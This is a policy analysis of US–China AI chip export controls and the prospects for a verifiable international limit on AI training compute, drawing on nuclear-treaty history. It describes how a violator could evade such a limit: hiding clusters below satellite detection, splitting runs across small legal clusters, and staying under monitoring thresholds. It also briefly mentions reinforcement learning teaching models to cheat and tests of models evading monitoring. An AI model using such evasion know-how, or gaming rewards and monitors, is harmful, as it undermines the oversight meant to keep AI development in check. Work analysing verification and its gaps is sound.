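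| **Deny chips** | Chipmaking spreads fastest, still on foreign machines | Chinese output grows slowest at first, then a separate supply chain may emerge |

Before 2018, American policy was roughly to sell both, except for the most advanced tools. Chinese fabs had little reason to buy domestic machines, so ASML and its peers kept their position. But China could build as many fabs as it could afford, so inspectors would eventually have had many more to visit.

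Denying China chips while selling it the tools to make them is the worst combination for a future limit on AI compute, because it gives Chinese chipmakers both customers who cannot buy from Nvidia and the foreign machines to serve them. Western policy since 2022 has come close to this in lithography. CNAS (2025) warned that ASML had sold 70% of its immersion machines to Chinese entities in 2024 and that Washington would lose its most powerful leverage if Beijing could make its own advanced chips. The allies would keep some influence through parts and servicing, but less than they get from being able to refuse to sell the machines.

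Congress is moving towards denying China both chipmaking tools, through the MATCH Act, and chips, through other bills. This would probably hold down Chinese chip production into the 2030s if US allies joined in. It would also give every Chinese fab a reason to help domestic lithography firms improve. ASML's finance chief has warned of this, though he has an interest in protecting the company's sales. If the forecasts for DUV are right, the supply chain would stay narrow for about another decade and then split in two. A compute limit agreed before the split could bring the new Chinese toolmakers under inspection as they grew. A limit attempted after it would have to deal with two supply chains, and China would have little to fear from losing access to the foreign one.

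The H200 episode suggests that selling chips to China while denying it tools would not work, because Beijing would let in too few chips. In theory, this policy is the best option, because Chinese fabs would lack the machines to expand and would eventually lose some customers to imports.

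## Whether limits on hardware still limit AI

A narrow supply chain helps limit AI only if developers need many new chips to make AI more capable. They need fewer new chips because those already installed keep working whatever happens at TSMC or ASML, and because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation.

### Installed chips and new chips

A cut-off stops only new chips, so how much it hurts a country depends on how fast others are adding them. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year, half of all chips are less than a year old, and a country that can't buy new ones will soon be far behind. If the stock grows by only 20% a year, other countries need almost four years to double theirs.

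Suppose two countries each have 100 units of computing power. One doubles its stock every year, while the other can't buy any more chips. After three years the first has 800 units and the second still has 100. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute both countries need for a given result by two-thirds each year. The blocked country then has an eighth of its rival's compute, but it can do work that would have taken 2,700 units at the start, 27 times what it could do then. That would satisfy supporters of denial, who mainly care about the size of the lead, but it would be little use to anyone trying to keep AI below a fixed level of capability.

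A joint limit poses a different problem, because inspectors have to find existing chips before they can monitor them. Barnett considers this much harder than tracking new production. Smuggled chips leave few formal records, some governments may keep chips in military data centres that they don't want inspected, and a state that expects a treaty has a reason to stockpile beforehand. Legal sales also make chips harder to find, because the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, even though a few large sites hold most of the world's AI compute.

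Rented compute further complicates the count. A chip may be in one country, its owner in another and the developer using it in a third, so a register of owners would not identify the developer unless data centres also reported their customers.

The hidden stock would shrink as chips aged, but perhaps more slowly than today. Companies now replace AI chips after a few years largely because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. A treaty that halted production would remove that reason, so owners of hidden chips would probably run them until they broke.

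### How many existing chips inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten use data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced all but 4.5 million of them to an owning company. Of those 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Knowing who owns a chip is easier than knowing where it is. Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold only about 15% of the 20.2 million. Governments could do better, because Epoch looked only for the biggest sites and cannot compel owners to answer questions, though an owner who wanted to hide chips would not answer truthfully.

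Satellites begin to miss sites below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because operators install cooling towers only when a site draws more than 5 to 10 megawatts. A row of towers beside a 1,850-square-metre building looks odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have even one. Electricity records don't reveal the smallest sites either, because millions of commercial customers use as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

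The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test. The four sites that the detection program missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so it is unclear whether the program can reliably detect sites that draw between 3.2 and 10. Intelligence agencies can presumably find smaller sites than one open-source program can, especially with help from informants.

It is useful to compare these sizes with what the chips could train. Developers often train with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a common working assumption, each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴. (The MIRI treaty's limits assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and higher utilisation, so the times below are two and a half times longer than theirs.)

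| H100s at the site | How easy it is to see | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴) | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 9.5 months | 2.4 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling resembles a hotel's | 29 days | 3 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it | 3 days | 9 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 21 hours | 29 days |

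A site that could pass for a hotel could thus repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in three months.

### Algorithmic progress

Developers also find better training data, model designs and training methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that this algorithmic progress cuts the requirement by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is presumably wide because researchers measure capability in different ways and can't see the methods that companies keep secret.

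Even the lowest of these rates would undermine a fixed limit within a few years. The draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. To reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

After five years of threefold gains, the same capability would need only

$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^5} \approx 4 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

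and the same 16 chips could supply that in about a week. The run would also fall below 10²² FLOP, where the treaty's monitoring begins, so it would break no rule.

Someone willing to train for a month would not have to wait five years. Sixteen chips could do the job in a month after 3.7 years if gains were threefold a year, after less than two years if they were tenfold, or after one year at the top rate of sixtyfold.

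The MIRI treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as chip production. Barnett thinks governments could track the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. But a researcher can work on an algorithm almost anywhere, so inspectors have no site like a fab to monitor. Restrictions on people would also matter less if AI systems did more of the research.

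Small clusters may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the example assumes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year. At that rate, it would take about six and a half years of progress before 16 chips could do the job in a month.

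That estimate is probably too slow for the industry as a whole, because Patel and Han used only public methods, at scales up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and left out the later stages of training. To explain their result, they argue that new model designs mainly made very large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and did less to reduce the compute that small runs need. Such progress helps developers who have many chips but does little for someone with 16.

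### The fall in pretraining loss

Unusually direct evidence on this question appeared in November 2026. Most AI models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the losses of its models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

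Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures with a colleague for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times.

Loss can fall because of better methods, more compute or both, but only better methods would make a hardware limit obsolete. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing the research. A LessWrong user gives a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with a lot of extra compute available. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As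 Measure of Intelligence* notes that the company's pretraining had indeed changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If this explanation is right, part of the acceleration is a one-off catch-up to which hardware contributed.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Progress on a standard index that combines many benchmarks did not speed up as much as the loss fell. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points to reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had almost identical losses, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the index. Developers can therefore make a model much more capable without improving its pretraining.

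METR's result is therefore good evidence that progress can accelerate suddenly, which is a problem for any treaty that takes years to revise. It is much weaker evidence that developers need fewer chips.

### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that some took much less (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). He credited many recent gains to better algorithms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵.

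Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run. As the table above shows, 10,000 H100s could complete such a run in less than ten months, and a site with that many chips is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might become dangerous sooner than their designers had assumed. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's estimates, but the point about the wording is correct.

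The disclosure counts most against the looser ceilings. If Nesov's guesses are roughly right, the two proposals that ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed every Claude model released in 2026. Both would also require licences for training above 10²⁵ FLOP, but restricting these models would then depend mostly on the licensing authority. The MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would still have stopped such runs at any site inspectors knew about. Algorithmic progress worsens this trade-off between strictness and ease of enforcement every year.

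### Distributed training and copied models

A developer could also try to divide a large run among many small clusters. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so they need to be close together with fast connections. Distributed methods let clusters train separately for longer and share results only occasionally, so ordinary internet links can be enough. Without any loss of efficiency, 60 clusters of 16 H100s could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The draft treaty would ban the combined run, although each cluster would be legal to own.

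Distributed training would lose some efficiency in practice, and each extra site would add to the risk that someone reveals it. Barnett still treats it as one of the main threats to compute limits, partly because frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in an unmonitored cluster, since large models need a lot of it. They could also lower the 16-chip limit, though that would bring many more universities and small companies under inspection. Other options are to ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or to rely on intelligence agencies.

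Once someone has trained a dangerous model, control over chips helps much less. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. Barnett concludes that governments should restrict training before such a model exists, because the alternative is monitoring almost every cluster able to run it.

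### What Chinese models show

Chinese developers have had the strongest reasons to manage with less compute. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, find that after the American controls of 2022, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less computation. Chinese developers also made more copies of open language-model projects on GitHub around major American policy events. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 among American developers.

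This fits the idea that denying access to hardware encourages efficiency, but doesn't prove it. ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the October 2022 controls and gave programmers everywhere a separate reason to take up language models. Copying a project is also a sign of interest and only weak evidence of how good the resulting models are.

DeepSeek is the usual example of success with limited hardware, and its V3 and R1 models showed how much computing power careful engineering can save. But the company trained them on H800s, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American rules at the time. The models are evidence that a Chinese company can do a lot with somewhat restricted foreign chips, but not that it could do the same with Chinese ones.

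By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest American models on public release. The gap to the frontier itself is larger, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger models that they haven't released. A lag of months looks surprisingly short next to an American lead of ten or fifteen to one in total compute. If a leader uses R times as much compute as a follower, and algorithmic progress reduces the requirement by a factor g each year, the follower can match the leader's present model after

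$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

provided that it learns the same methods. With R at 10 and g at 3, that is about two years. A lag of six months at the same g would imply that R was only about 1.7.

Three things could explain the difference. Algorithmic progress may be faster than threefold, since R = 10 gives a lag of under seven months when g is 60. American companies also divide their chips among several developers and hundreds of millions of users, so the American advantage in any single training run is much smaller than the national advantage in total chips. Anthropic's figures support this explanation. Finally, Chinese developers may learn directly from American models.

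In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a stronger model, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can cost much less than developing the same abilities through its own experiments. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is a standard technique, as Chinese officials reportedly say in its defence, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors.

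It is unclear how much distillation has narrowed the gap. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed American official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the answer. If the official is right, chip controls have worked better than the small gap suggests, because Chinese developers would be further behind if they relied only on their own research. Washington would then need to control access to models as well as chips.

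Distillation would be less of a threat to a joint limit, because a student model generally needs a stronger teacher, and a treaty that stopped developers from training stronger models would also prevent better teachers. Distillation could still make existing abilities cheaper to reproduce, so developers in more places could reach the level at which the treaty froze progress.

### What still takes large numbers of chips

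Compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, as Kaplan acknowledges. The 10²⁶ FLOP figure covers one training run. Developers also need chips to test ideas, most of which fail, to generate artificial training data, and to train the next model while customers use the current one. A secret project with a few thousand chips could repeat a method that someone else had discovered but would be at a serious disadvantage in discovering the next one. This is presumably why Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track.

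Using AI widely takes even more hardware. A language model performs about two operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number that it uses in the calculation) every time it processes a token, which is a word or part of one. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, and 100 million workers each have it process a million tokens a day. The daily total is

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{8} \times 10^{6} = 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

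This daily amount is nearly seven times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3's whole training run. Supplying it would take about 580,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and utilisation is usually lower when running models than when training them. The numbers of workers and tokens are invented, but demand on this scale would take up more than half the chips of a country with about a million H100-equivalents of its own design.

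Running a model of fixed quality gets cheaper over time. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. So far, though, people have responded by using better models for more work. Chinese black-market prices for H200 servers tripled in the year to October 2026, which would be hard to explain if efficiency had made chips unimportant.

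Denying a country chips therefore still greatly limits how much AI it can use in its economy and armed forces, even if its best model is delayed by only months. This helps less with a joint limit meant to prevent dangerous capabilities, because a single hidden model might be enough to defeat the limit. Chip controls would still slow a violator who needed thousands of copies of a model, for example to automate research.

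### Limiting capability instead of compute

Because compute has become a poorer guide to capability, some developers want to limit something closer to capability itself. OpenAI proposes that companies agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. This limit would account for algorithmic progress automatically, since it would apply however little compute a model needed to reach that loss.

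Kaplan supports measuring loss but objects to using it as the only limit. Such a limit would have held back GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, before the more capable o3, with a loss of 0.902. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining, because customers never see it. And a cap on pretraining might push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan would combine loss with benchmark results, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside evaluators, working inside the companies, test models before release.

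Chipmakers' records can't provide any of these measurements. An inspector at TSMC can count processors but can't tell how well the models trained on them will perform, so inspectors would need access to developers, including Chinese ones, to enforce a limit on capability. They could still use the supply chain to find out who has enough chips to be worth visiting.

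## Whether a contest over chips can become an agreement

Inspectors can visit developers only if governments let them in, and the two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, are competing over the chips that would be inspected. The two countries opened a new official dialogue on AI in 2026, but neither has offered to limit its own compute.

### What each side would give up

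The United States would lose some of its lead. In September 2026 President Trump put that lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. American companies would also have to stop using their newest chips to train better models, which is much of why they bought those chips.

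Under the MIRI draft treaty, China would have to postpone its plans for a chip industry that foreign countries cannot cut off. The United States could veto every new chipmaking tool in China. China would have a matching veto, but that would be of little help if the treaty collapsed and China still had no lithography industry.

Both governments would lose some secrecy. Barnett points out that each would have to prove to its rival that it had no large stock of untracked chips, which is hard without opening military data centres. Classified research raises the same difficulty, because even a government with no secret AI programme would have to let others confirm that. If the two sides could not trust any method of monitoring chips in use, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors check that they have no power. That would protect secrets fairly well, but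 nobody could use the AI models that had been running on those chips.

American companies would also object to letting Chinese officials near the computers that hold their models. Washington accuses Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale, so it would be reluctant to allow this.

### Freezing an unequal position

How unequal an agreement would be depends on what it limits. A cap on training runs would treat both countries alike, but capping each country's chips at present levels would preserve an American advantage of ten or fifteen to one. Even the MIRI draft, which bans the same training runs everywhere, would leave the United States able to run far more copies of existing models.

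A simple model shows why the weaker side might refuse. Suppose a government cares about its share of the two countries' combined AI power, and also about avoiding a catastrophe that would leave both with nothing. Let s be its share under an agreement, e the share it expects without one, and d the extra chance of catastrophe if the race continues. It signs if

$$s > (1-d)\,e \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad d > 1 - \frac{s}{e}$$

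If the United States has ten times as much AI compute as China, a freeze would leave China with about 9% of their combined total. If Beijing expects to reach 50% without an agreement, it should sign only if it thinks the race adds more than an 82% chance of catastrophe. An agreement that let China grow to 30% would lower that threshold to 40%. The United States would then have 70%. If Washington expects 95% without an agreement, it should sign only if it thinks the race adds more than a 26% chance of catastrophe.

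Few officials in either capital seem to think the risk is that high. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Even if racing caused all of that risk, it would be slightly below the level Washington needs in the example to accept the deal. The shares are invented, and governments care about more than relative power, but the model explains why a shared danger has to look very large before it outweighs an unequal deal.

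The expected shares in the example add up to 145%, so at least one government is too optimistic. Governments could easily make this mistake in practice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. It warns that two countries could go to war because each thinks it would win. The same uncertainty would make bargaining harder, because each country would ask for terms based on its own view of its chances.

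A country that leads in AI should also be more willing to accept a limit if it expects to lose its lead anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI leads disappear within months, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures predate the current models, and the strongest American ones are unreleased, so the gap may well be wider now. But if Abiri is right, Washington would give up less by accepting a limit than Trump supposes.

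Countries have sometimes accepted unequal limits. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of Britain's or America's, but Japanese resentment of the ratio grew, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. In 1972 the United States accepted a limit of 1,054 land-based missiles, against about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, partly because it had more bombers and was putting several warheads on each missile. The second case suggests that a country can accept a lower limit if it has an advantage elsewhere.

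China might therefore accept a lower ceiling on compute in return for concessions such as reliable chip imports or a ceiling that rose each year. Either would require the United States to sell China chips that it currently withholds.

### Waiting for parity

The means of enforcing a limit may be gone by the time the two countries are more evenly matched. Waiting until then might seem easier because equal limits would burden both countries about equally.

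Brown and Khan's scenario has China approaching parity in chip production in about ten years if it keeps importing lithography machines. If algorithmic progress continued at threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would then need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^{10}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

A single H100 could supply that in about 12 hours. At the slower rate that Patel and Han measured, 1.9 a year, it would take one H100 about 47 days, or 16 of them three days. A ten-year extrapolation is not very reliable, but even at the slower rate, a small office could do the work. China would also have a larger chip industry by then, so inspectors would have more factories to watch and the threat of a cut-off would be weaker.

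Barnett's ratings of what governments could undo support the same conclusion. A state's refusal to accept inspectors is reversible, because a new leader or a frightening accident could change its mind. Hardware that has spread into many hands is difficult to recover, and published algorithms are almost impossible to withdraw. The political obstacles to an agreement could therefore disappear after the technical ones had become permanent.

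Some delay may still be justified, because the technology for monitoring chips in use is immature and an agreement that failed publicly could discredit later attempts. But governments could prepare now by registering chips while most are easy to find, and negotiate later how many each side may use.

### Trust in verification hardware

Preparation of this kind has already aroused suspicion in China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors", or hidden ways for outsiders to gain access. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands that exported chips carry tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches and argued that adding them would help hackers. China has published no evidence that the H20 had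 a backdoor.

The demands included the Chip Security Act. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have given exporters 180 days after enactment to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. Officials would also have had to study further security features. The bill was meant to catch smugglers, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder what those features might be and whether the US government would use them in a crisis. Congress may now attach the bill to its annual defence legislation.

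A treaty would need similar technology. To check that a chip is still at its declared site, inspectors could use the same location check that the bill's supporters want. But Chinese officials may see it as a trap in a treaty if they first encountered it as a way to enforce an embargo. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, report that Chinese concern about Nvidia's hardware tracking also caused friction over the H200.

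It's hard to tell how much of this suspicion is sincere. Beijing was trying to steer companies towards domestic chips at the time, and a security scare served that purpose. Chinese companies kept ordering Nvidia's products in large numbers, which suggests they were not very convinced of the danger.

The Cold War also offers evidence that two governments can verify an agreement they both want despite an embargo. American inspectors began monitoring a Soviet missile factory in 1988, while CoCom was still keeping advanced computers from the Soviet Union. However, chip-based monitoring would require more trust than those inspections, which did not involve installing American equipment inside Soviet computers.

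Verifying a treaty requires knowing where chips are and roughly what they are doing, but not the power to turn them off remotely. Hendrycks and colleagues would combine monitoring and shutdown by having smuggled chips disable themselves. That is sensible against smugglers but would alarm a treaty partner, so negotiators could choose a design without the shutdown feature.

The two governments could also put the monitoring equipment outside the chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and nobody can examine all of them for a hidden circuit. A device that measures electricity or network traffic can be much simpler, and either country could build it from old chips. To guard against tampering, one side could make a batch of identical devices and let the other choose which to install and which to take home and dismantle. External devices would help both governments, since Washington would have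 no more reason to trust a Huawei chip's report on itself than Beijing has to trust an Nvidia chip's.

Better devices can't make up for slow access, though. Esposito and Sergi note that American officials need permission from Chinese authorities to check how a Chinese factory uses imported equipment, and getting it can take weeks. Ten thousand H100s could finish a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so the run could be over before inspectors arrived.

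### Pressure as something to trade

Supporters of export controls can reply that denying China chips is a stage in bargaining. On this view, China has little reason to limit its AI unless it gets something in return, and the controls give the United States something to offer.

NATO used this approach in December 1979, when it decided to place new American intermediate-range missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate them away. The missiles began to arrive in 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of that range. The treaty depended partly on Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power and wanted better relations. But the Soviet Union probably would not have given up its missiles if the United States had had none to trade.

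That bargain worked because NATO had said from the start what would make it give up the missiles. Washington has not told Beijing which limits on AI would lead it to lift the chip controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States will keep restricting advanced chips, and Trump has suggested that China may be able to buy Blackwells in a few years because they will be out of date. Beijing has little reason to accept limits on AI in exchange for chips it might be able to buy later anyway.

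The evidence that pressure can win smaller concessions is stronger. Since 2025, American and Chinese officials have traded concessions on chips and minerals, including suspensions of rules, and the truce over rare earths resulted from those exchanges. But these concessions all concerned trade, and either government could reverse them within days. A limit on compute would require China to give up a capability that it might not be able to rebuild in time, in return for chip sales that Washington could stop again.

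Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that holding separate meetings on chip exports might improve the atmosphere for talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This is probably good advice for a first meeting about accidents and testing. But keeping chips out of the talks would be a poor way to negotiate a limit on AI compute, because access to chips is the most valuable thing Washington could offer in exchange.

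### Nuclear suppliers and nuclear treaties

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step of nuclear production, starting with uranium mines. The American experts behind the idea had concluded that inspectors alone could not stop a country from misusing its own plants. Under the plan, no government could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

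Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. The commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. Moscow would have had to open its territory and abandon its project while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. Negotiators of a chip agreement would face the same dispute over sequence if Washington wanted inspections before it lifted controls and Beijing wanted the controls lifted first.

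The United States and Britain had also tried to control supply, buying up uranium ore through a joint trust from 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed the country lacked good ore. The Soviets took four years, having found more uranium at home and in Eastern Europe and obtained the design of an American bomb through spies.

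China has been cut off before. The Soviet Union withdrew its help with nuclear weapons in June 1959, and five years later China tested a bomb it had code-named 596, after the year and month of the withdrawal. Chinese leaders may see a closer parallel between that withdrawal and today's export controls than Americans do. The cases differ, though, because uranium can be mined in many places, while a country without EUV machines has to learn to build them.

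The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful, even though it preserved an inequality. It recognised only the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers. All other members had to forgo nuclear weapons. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology, assurance that their neighbours were under inspection, and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. Many also had the protection of an American or Soviet alliance. India rejected the bargain as discriminatory and never joined. China made similar complaints and joined only in 1992, when it already had a place among the five.

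In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier states responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common export conditions. The Soviet Union took part from the beginning, although the other members were mostly its rivals. France dropped plans to sell plutonium extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan, largely under American pressure.

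Pakistan then turned to enriching uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took home designs for enrichment centrifuges, and Pakistani agents bought parts from European firms. South Africa and Argentina also developed ways to enrich uranium. By 1991, Iraq had come close enough to doing so that the suppliers extended their controls to many ordinary industrial goods.

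Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. Supplier controls are part of the reason, because they raised the cost of a weapons programme and gave diplomats time to intervene. How much they contributed is hard to say, since many countries that could have built a bomb decided they were safer without one.

Centrifuges also show how a chokepoint can weaken. Early American enrichment plants forced uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, in some of the world's largest buildings at the time. A centrifuge plant can be much smaller and needs a small fraction of the electricity. No comparable shortcut exists for making AI chips, but algorithmic progress has a similar effect because it shrinks the site a violator has to hide.

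Chips differ from fissile material in other ways that matter to inspectors. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. But an H100 that trains a banned model is identical to one that runs a permitted model. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. That amount doesn't fall every year, but the compute needed to reach a given AI capability does, because algorithms improve. A stolen model can also be copied, unlike a bomb.

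Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear material. Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, but a hidden stock of chips loses much of its value within a decade if others can buy newer ones. Advanced chip production is also more concentrated than uranium mining ever was.

The nuclear suppliers limited other countries, not each other. When Washington and Moscow first capped their own missiles in 1972, they relied on satellites to count them, and neither depended on the other for parts. The suppliers' precedent therefore supports American and Chinese cooperation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small states, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, more than it supports a limit on the two powers themselves. It also gives some support to plans such as Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement, which would offer access in exchange for safeguards.

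### Official talks by December 2026

The United States and China had little to build on when their present talks began. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but not much followed. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the dialogue would help keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which is close to the cooperation that worked among nuclear suppliers.

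American and Chinese officials held their first session on AI in September as part of wider trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither statement mentions chips or a limit on training.

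Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards he said that China wanted to stop American progress, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim. Xi spoke only of keeping AI under human control, which is compatible with a limit on compute but doesn't commit China to one.

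Bessent gave the clearest account of the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. Shared tests could eventually help with a limit on capability, since negotiators would have to agree on how to measure capability.

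Six days later the US government announced its licensing rule for overseas data centres. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official summary mentioned chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

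Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which decisions this covers or how anyone would check compliance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" deserves little weight until one of the governments publishes terms.

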